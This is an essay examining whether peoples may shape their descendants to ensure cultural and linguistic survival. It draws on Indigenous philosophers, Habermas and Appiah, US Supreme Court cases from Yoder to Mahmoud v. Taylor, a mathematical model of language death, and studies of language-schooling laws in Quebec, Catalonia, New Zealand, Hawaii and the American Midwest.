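Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, understands survival as what he calls collective continuance. In *Settler Colonialism, Ecology, and Environmental Injustice* (2018) he explains this roughly as a people's capacity to decide for itself how to adapt to change while avoiding harms it could reasonably prevent. This capacity depends on relationships of responsibility among people and with the plants, animals and waters they live with. In the Great Lakes region, for example, an Anishinaabe girl learns what her people owe to wild rice by harvesting it with relatives who look after the beds. If a mine or a dam ruins the water, her relatives can no longer show her how to carry out that duty, though they can still tell her about it.

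Neither Whyte nor Patten requires a people to keep any particular belief or custom. But Patten looks at who controls the institutions that form the young, and a nation could control every school on its territory and still fail Whyte's test if the rice had gone. Whyte's account also explains why so many Indigenous claims about children are claims about land. It is less helpful when a community disagrees about which changes are harmful. Some may see a mine as the ruin of the rice beds, while others see it as a source of jobs that will keep their children from moving away.

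An argument from duty begins with a person who has obligations she did not choose, as a daughter does, whereas Kymlicka's begins with an individual who needs options. Such a view could easily justify forcing the young to conform, but it need not. Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, a Michi Saagiig Nishnaabeg writer, retells in *Land as Pedagogy* (2014) a story about a girl who learns to collect maple sap by watching a squirrel. Her mother believes her, and the whole community learns from her. Simpson takes the story to show that children learn best through their own curiosity, with adults who love them, and she thinks coercion has no place in such learning.

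The Anishinaabe novelist and critic Gerald Vizenor gave the word "survivance" a second meaning, "an active sense of presence" kept up above all in stories. He contrasts it with tragedy and with what he calls victimry, the habit of seeing Native people only as casualties. In Quebec, *survivance* is a goal that a government could fail to reach, because there might one day be too few French-speakers. In Vizenor's sense, a people practises survivance whenever it tells its own stories, jokes included, instead of living up to other people's idea of an Indian. His work gives little support to anyone who wants to settle in advance what descendants will believe, since his fiction mocks people who cling to a fixed idea of what Indians are. His rejection of victimry is also hard to reconcile with the claim to repair, because people who make that claim have to dwell on the damage.

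Vizenor does not reject liberal freedoms, though. He was the main author of a constitution for the White Earth Nation in Minnesota that protects freedom of thought and artistic irony. It would also have replaced the requirement that members have a quarter tribal "blood" with one based on descent. Voters approved it by a large majority in 2013, but disputes within the nation's government kept it from taking effect.

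### Who speaks for the nation's children

Disputes like the one at White Earth are common, because membership rules decide which children a nation may claim. Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community near Montreal, decided in 1981 that members who married non-Indigenous people would lose the right to live there. Supporters feared for a small territory next to a large city. Affected members sued, and in 2018 a Quebec court found that the rule discriminated against them. In *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), Audra Simpson, an anthropologist from Kahnawà:ke, describes people who argue painfully about who belongs but deny that Canada or the United States has the authority to settle it.

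Some Indigenous women have wanted outside protection. In 1992 talks on a constitutional amendment that would have recognized Indigenous self-government, the Native Women's Association of Canada wanted the Canadian Charter of Rights to bind Indigenous governments, while the main organization of chiefs resisted. The women were cautious in particular because Canadian law had, until 1985, taken Indian status from women who married outsiders, and some chiefs had opposed changing that law.

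Schooling has long divided Indigenous communities. At the Hopi village of Orayvi, in Arizona, officials called those willing to send their children to government schools "Friendlies" and those who were unwilling "Hostiles." In 1895 the army imprisoned nineteen Hostiles on Alcatraz, and in 1906 the Hostiles left to found their own village. Historians disagree about how much the quarrel over schools contributed to the split. Willingness to use the schools did not necessarily mean giving up on being Hopi. Gorsuch notes that tribes negotiated more than 150 treaties with provisions on education, and many leaders hoped for schools that would combine their own teaching with the skills their children now needed.

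A more recent dispute concerned language. In 2014 the Navajo Nation's courts disqualified Chris Deschene, a leading candidate for president, because he did not speak Navajo fluently. The next year Navajo voters relaxed the requirement so that they could judge a candidate's fluency themselves. Older speakers had good reason to fear for the language, but a strict rule would have excluded a growing number of younger Navajo from leading the nation.

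### Claims that do not need a past wrong

If Canada and the United States had kept every treaty and never opened a boarding school, Indigenous peoples would have no claim to repair. They would still have a claim to self-government, which requires only that a people governed itself and never gave up the right to do so. A Potawatomi mother would also still have duties to her ancestors and land. But these duties mainly explain why she should teach her children, and outsiders who do not share them would probably treat them much as they treat a parent's religion. She would need self-government to turn her duty into public authority over a school. The claim to protection from domination depends on a present wrong, so it would help a people that had lost its power only last year but would lapse once the domination ended.

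A.L.M.'s case tests how far these grounds reach. His parents had not wronged the Navajo Nation, so the United States' debt to the Nation can't by itself explain why the Nation should overrule them. Self-government is a better explanation, since every government sometimes overrules parents, but governments don't usually have this much power over citizens who live elsewhere. France could not expect a Texas court to send the child of two French citizens to strangers in Lyon when both parents wanted him to stay with the family he knew. The Navajo Nation can ask for more because American officials spent a century taking children from communities like its own. Its power over children like A.L.M. therefore depends on both grounds, and will become harder to defend as the damage from those removals heals.

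## Does aiming at survival wrong the descendants it shapes?

A.L.M.'s parents, his foster parents and the Navajo Nation all had views about who should raise him, but he was too young to have one. Survival claims always concern people who are too young to have a view or not yet born. A critic can grant that a people has suffered a great injustice and is entitled to govern itself, and still object that its children do not exist to keep it going.

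Two philosophers made this objection in an expanded edition of the book that contains Taylor's essay on Quebec. Jürgen Habermas (1994), in *Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State*, argued that a state cannot guarantee a culture's survival without taking away a freedom that the culture's members need. Appiah (1994), in *Identity, Authenticity, Survival*, compared a generation that insists on its culture's survival to parents who insist on choosing their daughter's husband.

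### Cultures are not endangered species

Habermas supports much of what minorities ask for. People form their identities within a culture, so respecting them includes protecting that culture, and he accepts that this can require subsidies, public services and powers of self-administration. He adds that Indigenous peoples have special moral reasons for their claims, because the majority took over their country. But he thinks a state protects a culture for the sake of its members, and should not conserve it as biologists conserve a species.

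Zookeepers can breed pandas without the animals' agreement, but a culture continues only if the people who grow up in it find it convincing enough to take it up as their own, usually with changes. A state can give them the opportunity to do this, but it can't guarantee that they will, because the guarantee would have to hold even if they were unconvinced. Guaranteeing survival would therefore deprive members of "the very freedom to say yes or no" that Habermas thinks they need to make a heritage their own.

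He claims that the young are entitled to refuse a tradition, and that a guarantee of its survival is self-defeating because people cannot really take over one they were never free to reject. He limits the second claim to cultures whose members know that other people live differently and expect reasons for their own way of life. As evidence, he notes that industrialization crushed many older ways of life in Europe, while the urban culture of the nineteenth century preserved some of its features by transforming itself.

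These examples show that cultures have to adapt, but they do not show that compulsion fails. French schools once punished children for speaking Breton, and many of those children's descendants now speak French as their own language and feel as French as anyone in Paris, so compulsion can evidently produce real attachment. The moral claim is stronger because it would still apply if every policy of this kind worked.

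A defender of Quebec's laws could correctly reply that they only improve the odds of survival and don't guarantee it. But a claim to future members, unlike a claim to fair support, goes unmet if the young lose interest, so a government that pursues it will be tempted to respond to empty classrooms with more pressure. The aim sets no limit on that pressure, and Taylor's list of fundamental liberties doesn't cover the language of schooling.

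### Appiah's island and the reluctant daughter

Appiah agrees with Taylor that a liberal state may pursue some collective goals, but he doesn't think that survival through indefinite future generations is one of them. He argues that if people who want French Canadian identity to survive only wanted somebody to speak Quebec French and keep up Quebec customs, Canada could pay a group of unrelated people to do it on an island in the South Pacific. This would satisfy nobody, because they want their own descendants to carry on the language and customs. So the claim can only be met by particular people, who have not volunteered.

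Appiah then considers British families of Indian origin in which the parents want an arranged marriage and the daughter does not. Liberals side with the daughter because they respect her autonomy. Appiah can't see why it would be any better for a whole generation to impose a form of life on the next, and he thinks it would be worse still to impose it on later generations.

The comparison works best for young people who already have wishes of their own, such as an eighteen-year-old Quebecer who wants to attend an English-language CEGEP. A six-year-old seldom has a considered view about the language she is taught in, so she is less like a daughter who knows what she is refusing when she refuses a husband. Learning French also leaves her plenty of room to learn English, while marrying one man rules out marrying another.

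Appiah says that survival and autonomy must be compatible in principle, because otherwise every liberal society would die out in a generation. In his view, adults have to help children make themselves according to the adults' own values, "because children do not begin with values of their own". He thinks that schools must teach more than tolerance, since children who learn only to put up with other people's ideals may grow up with ideals that liberals could not live with. He also wants the state to protect children's autonomy from their parents, churches and communities as they develop identities of their own.

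Appiah still says that requiring "ethnically" francophone parents to school their children in French "steps over a boundary". If adults may give children liberal values before the children can judge those values, it isn't clear why they may not also give them French. He admits that there is no bright line between recognizing a group and compelling its members.

### When does bringing up a child become imposing on her?

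Consent can't distinguish upbringings that wrong a child from those that don't, because no small child consents to her upbringing. Later gratitude can't either, since people whose elders had thoroughly indoctrinated them would also be grateful.

An objection based on motive looks more promising. Perhaps adults may shape a child for her own good but not for the good of the group. Calvin Isaac told Congress that Choctaw children were the "only real means" of passing on the tribe's heritage, which will worry anyone who agrees with Kant that we should never treat a person merely as a means. But he was objecting to officials taking children from their families, which was a loss to the children as well as the tribe. Parents usually have mixed motives. A father may teach his son Welsh both to keep the language alive and to let the boy talk to his grandmother, and it would be silly to accuse him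 of using the boy. The motive matters when the two aims conflict, because a group that puts its survival first will then accept a worse life for the child.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg describes rights that adults hold in trust for a child until she can use them, such as the right to choose her own religion or career. Someone can violate such a right long before the child can exercise it, by taking away options she would have had as an adult. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a public pavement, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so later. Parents who never let their daughter learn to read would violate her right to choose an occupation, even if she had no occupation in mind at seven.

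Feinberg's idea explains why indoctrination is wrong even if it leaves people content, since it takes away choices they were entitled to make. It also allows adults to teach children a religion or a language, as long as they do not close off other religions or languages. He thinks education should send a young person into the world with as many opportunities as possible. The Amish were testing that idea in court before he published it.

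### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The Amish won their exemption from the last two years of compulsory schooling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the basic facts of which are reprinted by Teaching American History. Three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, refused to send their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, to school after the eighth grade. A local court fined each man five dollars.

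The Amish fathers did not object to reading, writing and arithmetic. They thought high school would teach their children to value competition and worldly success at the age when young Amish learn to farm or keep house alongside their elders and prepare to join the church. A scholar of Amish life testified that compulsory high school might eventually destroy the Amish community. The fathers were therefore partly making a claim about survival, although they had to present it to the judges as a claim about their own religious freedom.

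The US Supreme Court ruled for the Amish parents in 1972. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law forced them to act against their faith, and that Wisconsin needed a very strong reason for this. The state said that schooling prepares children to be citizens and to support themselves. Burger answered that the Amish had been law-abiding and self-supporting for centuries, and that they still trained their children after the eighth grade, but outside classrooms. He wrote that someone who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did, would not qualify for the exemption.

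Wisconsin also raised the problem of the children who leave. Burger thought the claim that they would be unable to cope was speculative. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, took the problem more seriously. According to Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, he pointed out that many young Amish did leave when they came of age and had to make their way like everyone else.

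Justice William O. Douglas thought the Court should have focused on the children rather than their parents. "It is the future of the student, not the future of the parents", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the civics site Oyez Oyez Oh Yay. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views, so he agreed with the ruling in her case and dissented in the other two. He wanted a court to hear from Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller before their fathers' beliefs kept them out of high school for good. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, notes that three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed. Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record suggested that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. Chief Justice Burger left open what should happen if an Amish child wanted to go to high school and her parents refused.

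Douglas was right that the children's views mattered, but the Court would have learned less from asking them than he supposed. A fifteen-year-old who has lived entirely among the Amish may well mean it when she says she shares their faith, but her answer is a product of the upbringing whose fairness is in question. If she says she wants to go to school, her answer is much better evidence, because she gives it in spite of that upbringing. A court could therefore use Douglas's hearing to help a child who objected, but it would learn little from a child who agreed.

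Feinberg thought that two more years of basic schooling would make so little difference to anyone's career that the harm to the Amish community from requiring them might outweigh the benefit. But he also thought that parents who take a bright child out of school invade the rights they hold in trust for her, even when she is sixteen and the law allows it.

The Amish do leave the choice to join the church unusually open. They baptize people as young adults, so nobody joins without agreeing to, and the strictest communities generally shun members who leave after baptism but not those who never join. Habermas cites *Yoder* when he remarks that even the relatively closed Amish have to leave later generations the option of going elsewhere. But a young man with eight years of schooling, whose whole family is in the church, has fewer alternatives than one who could also become a doctor. He is formally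 as free to refuse as any convert, but refusing is much harder for him.

### What *Mahmoud v. Taylor* added

For fifty years, many lower courts treated *Yoder* as a special exception for the Amish. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) turned it into a general rule. (This Taylor is a school superintendent, not the philosopher.) In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children aged about five to eleven. In one, a prince marries a knight, and in another, a girl is puzzled by her uncle's engagement to a man. At first the schools told parents when teachers would use the books and let them take their children out of those lessons. The board ended this in 2023, saying too many families were opting out and children who saw classmates leave might feel stigmatized. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued.

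Six justices sided with the parents. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a government burdens parents' religion when it makes them submit their children to teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they wish to pass on. Whether teaching does this depends on the facts, including the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses pupils to conform. Alito gave weight to the board's guidance for teachers, which suggested telling a child that it was "hurtful" to say that someone born a girl can't be a boy. The Court ordered the schools to give notice and allow opt-outs while the case continued. The case ended with a permanent injunction requiring the same and $1.5 million in damages, according to Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Montgomery County forced to pay religious families $1.5 million* (2026), which includes a statement from the parents'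 lawyers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent reads *Yoder* more narrowly. The Amish won, she argued, because the law forced them to violate their religion by sending their children away during the years when the children needed to learn Amish life at home. Nobody in Montgomery County had to give up a belief or affirm a new one. A child who hears a story about two princes encounters an idea her parents reject, and Sotomayor thought a democracy could not protect its citizens from such encounters.

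On coercion, Sotomayor's reading fits the facts of *Yoder* better, but the majority had a point that small children tend to believe a teacher they love. They believe their parents for the same reason. If a five-year-old's trust makes a teacher's influence dangerous, it makes a father's influence powerful too, and the Court treats that influence as something to protect. This can be defended, because parents know their children better and love them more than a school board does. But it is still a judgment about which adults should shape the child, and it doesn't show that the child is freer as a result.

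Douglas's question came up at a board meeting, when a pupil asked the board to let "students like me" opt out because of her religion. A board member later wondered how far she was "parroting dogma" from her parents. Perhaps she was. But if officials discount every child who agrees with her parents, they will listen only to children who rebel, and they would have the same reason to suspect a child who agrees with her teachers.

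In March 2026 the Court extended *Mahmoud* to a case in which children's own wishes had legal effect. California's policies discouraged schools from telling parents that a child was living as another gender at school unless the child consented. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, an emergency order, the majority found that these policies probably violated the rights of both religious parents and parents who objected on other grounds (Walsh, *Supreme Court Backs Parents in School Gender Disclosure Fight*, 2026). The unsigned opinion says that parents, not the state, have "primary authority" over children's upbringing (Colorado Politics, *Supreme Court hands California parents win over secret gender transition policy*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan objected that a question this hard needed full argument. Justice Amy Coney Barrett stressed in her concurrence that the ruling was preliminary.

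*Mahmoud* has limits, however. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld, by nine votes to eight, a Texas law that requires the Ten Commandments to be posted in every public classroom. The majority found that *Mahmoud* did not apply because the Texas law involves no teaching, according to JNS's *Fifth Circuit upholds Texas law requiring Ten Commandments in classrooms*. The dissenters saw "subtle coercive pressure" on a captive audience. If a storybook read a few times a year shapes a child, a text she sees every day probably does too.

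These rulings give limited help to a people that wants to survive. *Mahmoud* rests on religion alone, a feature that law professor L. Joe Dunman examines in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026). Parents who care about a language have to rely on older cases such as *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), in which the Court struck down a ban on teaching German to young children. These rights also belong to parents, not to peoples. An Amish mother who wanted her son to attend high school could use them against her elders, and they would be more useful to a francophone couple who wanted English schooling than to Quebec's government.

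### Nobody grows up without a culture

Defenders of survival claims can answer Habermas and Appiah that children will be shaped whatever the minority does. If a Welsh-speaking village gives up its school, its children learn English, support English football clubs and pick up English ideas about success, and nobody asks their permission. The Texas posters are a more deliberate example of a majority shaping children. So a critic who objects only when a minority shapes its children favors the majority's influence.

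Under this reply, as in Kymlicka's argument about nation-building, a minority may do only what a majority may rightly do. Some ways of shaping children are worse than others. A village that teaches in Welsh and a sect that teaches that outsiders are devils both influence their children, so anyone who thinks the difference matters needs a way to compare upbringings.

Counting the options a child has, as Feinberg suggests, is a poor way to judge whether an upbringing wrongs the child. No upbringing can keep every option open, since a child who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably not become a gymnast. The philosopher Claudia Mills, in a 2003 reply to Feinberg, argues that parents who try to do so give their children a shallow sample of many lives and no real acquaintance with any. Counting options would also favour the largest cultures. English opens more careers than Haida,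 so parents who maximized their children's options would have to raise them mainly in English.

But the idea of an open future, properly applied, can support minority languages. People rarely become fully at home in a language they first encounter as adults, especially one with few speakers and no films or newspapers. English is so widespread that a Haida child will almost certainly learn it. If she doesn't hear Haida when she is small, she loses that option more or less permanently. If she starts school in Haida, she loses very little English, as long as the school also teaches it well. Someone who wants to preserve her choices should therefore start with the language that will be harder to learn later.

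Another reply, from the political theorist William Galston, is that a secure tradition can help people choose. He thinks children in liberal societies are in more danger of believing nothing very deeply than of believing something too deeply. Someone raised as a serious Catholic who reads an atheist has convictions to test the argument against, and something to lose if she changes her mind. Shelley Burtt, another political theorist, argues that parents owe their children what they need to grow into capable and decent adults, not the widest possible range of futures. She also thinks religious schooling can help children question the values of the society around them, which otherwise reach them unopposed through television and friends.

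Both are persuasive about how people come to reason. Many people reason well about religion because they were brought up in one. But the argument supports a firm upbringing only if that upbringing leads to reasoning. A girl with a strong faith whose teachers have told her that doubt is a sin isn't allowed to test her convictions. Galston accepts something like this in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002). He would let groups bring up children in ways that do little for autonomy, provided that members can really leave. This requires that they know about other ways of life, can assess them, have not been brainwashed, and are fit to take part in at least one of them.

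### Three questions for a school-language law

Habermas and Galston disagree about how much a state should care about autonomy, but their requirements are similar. Habermas wants every citizen to be able to grow up in a cultural heritage, meet other cultures, and then continue the heritage, transform it or turn away from it. These requirements raise three questions about any survival policy: whether descendants can learn about alternatives, whether they can leave, and whether they can change the tradition from within. Compulsory schooling in a minority language is a good test case because it binds children who have not agreed to it, and its stated purpose is often survival.

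Quebec does well on the first question. Its French schools teach English as a subject from the first year, and any child in Montreal can hear it on the street. A school that taught only the minority language, in a region without much outside media, would do badly. A school that taught the majority's language but described the majority as corrupt would also do badly, because knowing that other people exist does little for a child who has learned to despise them.

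Leaving is harder to judge. A francophone who wants to live in English can do so without changing her citizenship or losing her family, and she can study at an English-language university. But she may find it harder than if she had gone to an English school, which her parents could have chosen if they could pay for an unsubsidized private one. Quebec thus lets richer parents pay to avoid a duty that it describes as common to all. Still, making it somewhat harder to leave is far less serious than making people unfit for life elsewhere. Fairly small changes could have that effect, such as cutting back the teaching of English or refusing to recognize diplomas from outside the province.

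The third question is whether the people a policy shapes keep the power to change it. Bill 101 passes, because the people it educated keep the liberties they would need to repeal it, and the five-year limit on the notwithstanding clause requires the legislature to vote again on parts of the law. A rule that gave the vote only to fluent French-speakers would fail, because it would exclude the voters most likely to object. Under Bill 101, the children of immigrants had to attend French schools because their parents had come to Quebec, and they now help decide what the province teaches their own children.

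By these standards, Quebec's rule for young children does not wrong them, though Appiah judges it more harshly. His objection to how the rule sorts people is stronger. A child can generally attend a publicly funded English school only if a parent had most of his or her primary schooling in English in Canada, so the child's ancestry largely decides which schools are open to her. Quebec could remove that objection by sending everyone to French schools, but that would take away the institutions of its own English-speaking minority. Most people would think that a worse injustice, so Quebec probably has to accept the sorting to protect two minorities at once.

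Quebec's plan for its CEGEPs is harder to defend, because many of the students are adults. Appiah (2001) holds in *The State and the Shaping of Identity* that others, including governments, may advise an adult on how to live but may not coerce her for her own good. The plan would not stop students from learning of alternatives, leaving or voting, so it satisfies the three questions much as the rule for primary schools does. But those questions test only whether an upbringing leaves people able to choose, and a government needs a different justification for overruling people who already can.

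The second question is hardest for nations with small languages. French has textbooks in every subject, universities and many millions of speakers, so a pupil taught in French can become an engineer almost anywhere in the French-speaking world. A language like Haida has no chemistry textbooks and very few fluent teachers. If a nation required all schooling up to sixteen to be in such a language, its young people could know about other lives, and vote to change the rule, and still be unfit to live anywhere else. To avoid this, the nation would also have to teach them English well, and fluency in English is one reason young people stop using the smaller language.

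## Do schools and language laws pass on languages, identities and values?

*Modelling the dynamics of language death* (Abrams and Strogatz, 2003) uses a single equation to show how a language can die even if nobody forbids it. The equation also suggests what a language law would have to change to save a language.

### How a language dies without a ban

Suppose that everyone in a region speaks either Welsh or English, and that people sometimes switch. Let x be the share who speak Welsh. Let s, a number between 0 and 1, be the status of Welsh, meaning the social and economic opportunities it gives its speakers. English then has status 1 − s. In the model, the share of Welsh-speakers changes at this rate:

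dx/dt = c[(1 − x)·s·xᵃ − x·(1 − s)·(1 − x)ᵃ]

The first term is the rate at which people switch from English to Welsh. English-speakers make up a share 1 − x of the region, and each is more likely to switch if Welsh has higher status or more speakers. The second term is the rate of switching from Welsh to English, which works the same way. The constant c sets the pace of switching, and the exponent a sets how strongly a language's number of speakers attracts new ones. If a is greater than 1, doubling the number of speakers more than doubles the language's attractiveness.

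Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. To their surprise, the exponent a was roughly constant across cultures, averaging 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The share of people who speak Welsh, x, holds steady when the two flows are equal. This happens when x/(1 − x) equals (1 − s)/s raised to the power 1/(a − 1), where s is the status of Welsh. With a = 1.31, that power is about 3.2. If Welsh has a status of 0.45, slightly below that of English, the flows balance when about 66% of people speak it. If its status is 0.40, they balance at about 79%. Welsh eventually dies out if its share starts below the balance point, and English dies out if the share of Welsh speakers starts above it.

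A language can be in decline while most people still speak it. In the model, if 60% of the region speaks Welsh and its status is 0.45, about 99 people give it up for every 92 who take it up. Each loss makes Welsh slightly less attractive to everyone else, so the gap widens. This happens even though the model doesn't assume that anyone dislikes Welsh or wants it to disappear.

The thresholds depend heavily on a, so they are much less certain than they look when written as two-digit percentages. The table gives the share of speakers a language needs at the average value of a and at one standard deviation above and below it.

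| Status of the language | a = 1.31 | a = 1.56 | a = 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 66% | 59% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 79% | 67% | 99.9% |

If a were below 1, the same equation would let both languages last indefinitely.

A government can't easily change how many people speak a language, but it may be able to change the language's status. In Abrams and Strogatz's model, raising status from 0.40 to 0.45 would turn decline into growth for a language that 70% of people speak. They give Quebec French as an example of how policy, education and advertising have slowed a language's decline. They also found that two competing languages can both survive if a policy keeps adjusting one language's status in response to its decline.

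### What the model leaves out

The equation leaves out people who speak both languages. This is a serious omission, since nearly all Welsh-speakers also speak English, and families usually lose a language through a bilingual generation. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but argue that in most of them the two groups lived apart until recently, so competition between the languages has only just begun.

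Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added bilinguals to the model, along with a measure of how similar the two languages are. It runs from 0, when monolingual speakers of the two languages can't converse with each other, to 1, when the languages are identical. They fitted this version to Galician and Spanish and got a similarity of 0.80 and a status for Galician of only 0.26. In the original equation, a language with that status and their value of *a* would need about 89% of the population to survive. In their version, a stable bilingual society is possible if the languages are similar enough. That is encouraging for Galician and Catalan, but not for Haida, which has no proven relatives.

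Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence*, included the effects of memory and learning on language shift and found that two languages can then coexist even without being similar. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review by physicists, describes how others soon challenged the original model over geography and bilingualism. According to the review, the model is still useful for describing clear limiting cases, and that seems the right use for it. The model shows that a language can decline without being banned, but it can't predict when a language will die.

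Another difficulty is that nobody can measure status directly. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* points out that researchers have trouble giving such parameters a real-world meaning. Abrams and Strogatz infer the status of Welsh from the decline they want to explain, so their model can't predict whether a new television channel would raise it to 0.45 or leave it at 0.40. Predicting its effect requires evidence from places that have tried one.

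### Do language laws produce speakers?

Bill 101 changed where children in Quebec go to school. In the early 1970s, roughly 85% of pupils whose first language was neither French nor English attended English schools. Today about 90% attend French schools. What language they speak as adults, particularly to their own children, is a harder question.

Census figures in Bourhis (2021), *On the Planned Decline of English Education in Quebec*, show that the share of Quebecers who know French rose from 88.5% in 1971 to 94.5% in 2016. As a home language, English fell from 14.7% to 10.7% and other languages rose from 4.5% to 8.6%, which leaves French at about 81% in both years. Much of the fall in English reflects English-speakers leaving the province. On these figures, more people learned French, but the share who spoke it at home didn't grow.

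That could still count as a success, because French might have lost ground without the law. Nobody can observe Quebec without the law, and its effect is harder to estimate because knowledge of French was already rising among people with other first languages. The Hub, a Canadian commentary site, notes that among Quebecers whose first language was not French, the share of women who could speak it rose from 28% in 1951 to 37% in 1971, and the share of men from 36% to 43%. Some immigrants had also begun to choose French schools before the strict laws of the 1970s.

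Two studies try to separate the effect of Quebec's Bill 101 from other causes. Bélanger (2011) analysed two-parent families with children under fifteen in the 2006 census, and found that the law helps explain whether immigrant parents pass on French or English. *Quebec's new language dynamic* (2019), by Charles Castonguay, a mathematician who has long warned about the decline of French, covers a longer period. He attributes most of the gain for French among immigrants since 1991 to where they came from, since many arrived from former French colonies or from countries with Romance languages. He finds that the law's schooling rules played a significant supporting role, while its rules promoting French at work did not. He adds that more francophones are switching to English, especially around Montreal. Both studies measured language, so they can't show whether immigrants who speak French at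 home also feel Québécois.

Catalonia provides a cleaner test. Under Franco, its schools taught only in Spanish. After a 1983 law they moved gradually to teaching mainly in Catalan, so a person's year of birth largely determined how much Catalan schooling she had. Because of mass migration from the rest of Spain, about half the population spoke Spanish as a first language. Children from Spanish-speaking homes gained most from the reform, because those from Catalan-speaking homes already knew Catalan.

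Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo (2018), in *Linguistic Skills and the Intergenerational Transmission of Language*, used this difference to estimate the effect on the next generation. They compared changes across birth years among native Spanish speakers with changes among native Catalan speakers. A full course of Catalan schooling raised native Spanish speakers' Catalan by about one point on a ten-point scale. Each extra point raised their use of Catalan with their children by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, closing about 18% of the gap between them and native Catalan speakers. The result held when they excluded linguistically mixed couples, so it isn't just that better Catalan helped people marry Catalan speakers.

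These effects are modest, but they extend to children whom the reform did not directly affect, as a claim to shape future members requires. The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Catalan also has advantages that most threatened languages lack. It is close to Spanish, employers reward it, and its native speakers never stopped using it with their children.

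Māori and Hawaiian had much less to build on. Māori families opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, in 1982, and within about ten years some 14,000 children attended one. Yet the share of Māori who told the census they could hold a conversation in the language fell from about 25% in 1996 to about 21% in 2013 and 2018. This doesn't show that the preschools failed, because older native speakers were dying throughout the period and many children went on from immersion to English-language schools. In Hawaii, perhaps fifty children spoke Hawaiian in the early 1980s. Activists opened a preschool on the Māori model in 1984. By the 2010s more than 18,000 people said they spoke Hawaiian at home.

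The Hawaiian increase is too large to be due to chance, though people often overstate their fluency in a language they love. Neither country has a comparison group like Catalonia's, because parents choose immersion and those who choose it already care about the language. The evidence does show that schools can produce speakers where families have stopped doing so. It is less clear whether those speakers then raise children in the language. If they don't, the language will survive only as long as schools teach it.

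### Do they produce a sense of belonging?

Economists first thought that Catalan schooling also made people feel more Catalan. *Education, language and identity* (Clots-Figueras and Masella, 2013) found that people who had spent more years in the reformed schools reported feeling more Catalan, even if their parents came from elsewhere. This schooling also seemed to make them more favourable to parties that wanted greater autonomy. An earlier study by Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues, *Compulsory language educational policies and identity formation*, compared Catalonia, where the reform was compulsory, with the Basque Country, where parents could choose the language of schooling, and found an effect on identity only in Catalonia.

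*Bilingual Education and Identity* (Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2025) challenges the 2013 result. Clots-Figueras and Masella used a single survey from 2001, in which everyone of a given age was born in the same year, so they could not directly separate the effect of Catalan schooling from the effect of being young. They had to assume a particular curve for how identity changes with age, and the schooling effect disappeared when Caminal and colleagues used a simpler curve. One of the 2013 measures also counted people who felt equally Spanish and Catalan as Catalan, so nearly everyone qualified.

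The newer study pools surveys from 2014 to 2020, with 18,081 respondents, so it can compare people born in the same year at different ages. Overall, Catalan schooling had almost no effect on support for independence or on the language people identified with. Ten years of it lowered the share who felt "only Catalan" by about 5 percentage points, from 38% among people who had none.

The fall in the share of people who felt only Catalan came entirely from those with a non-Catalan background. Among native Spanish speakers, 15% of those whom the reform missed felt only Catalan, and full exposure cut this by about 9 points. Among native Catalan speakers the effect was zero. The authors suspect a backlash, in which families worked harder to preserve a Spanish identity because the school was teaching in Catalan. They also mention another explanation that fits their findings, which is that pupils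 came to see Catalan as everyone's language instead of a marker of one group, and so could learn it without changing how they saw themselves.

I expect the answers also reflect their time, since the surveys span the years around the illegal independence referendum of 2017. The study is still a working paper. But the reform seems to have taught many native Spanish speakers to use Catalan with their children without making them feel more Catalan, which would help a government that wanted more speakers but not one that wanted a more united nation.

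The best evidence of backlash comes from the United States. During and after the First World War, several states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools, and Ohio and Indiana passed laws aimed at German in particular. Fouka (2020), in *Backlash*, followed the children of German immigrants who lived near the borders between these states and Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She measured the difference between those who were at school during the ban and those slightly too old for it, then compared it with the difference between the same age groups across the border. This removes the influence of anything that affected all German-Americans of a given age, or everyone in a given state.

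In Fouka's 2016 version of the study, children with two German parents who lived under the ban were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German names, by about the difference in Germanness between Ted and Adelbert. The backlash was stronger where Germans were a smaller minority, and weaker or reversed among children with only one German parent. Fouka thinks parents compensated at home and in church for what the school had stopped teaching, and worked hardest where their children had few German friends.

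All three outcomes measure identity, and the German language fared worse. Even after *Meyer v. Nebraska* ended the bans on German in private schools, most church schools never resumed teaching in German, and the number of high school students who studied it did not recover. German-Americans seem to have kept a sense of being German while losing the language, much as the Irish did.

Hostility to Germans may have differed across the state borders, so the children in Fouka's comparison may have been reacting to their neighbours as well as to the law. She argues that campaigns against German were equally intense in most Midwestern states, and that the outcome often depended on who happened to run a state's schools. Volunteering is also an odd measure, since the United States was fighting Germany. Still, the evidence from names and marriages supports the same conclusion.

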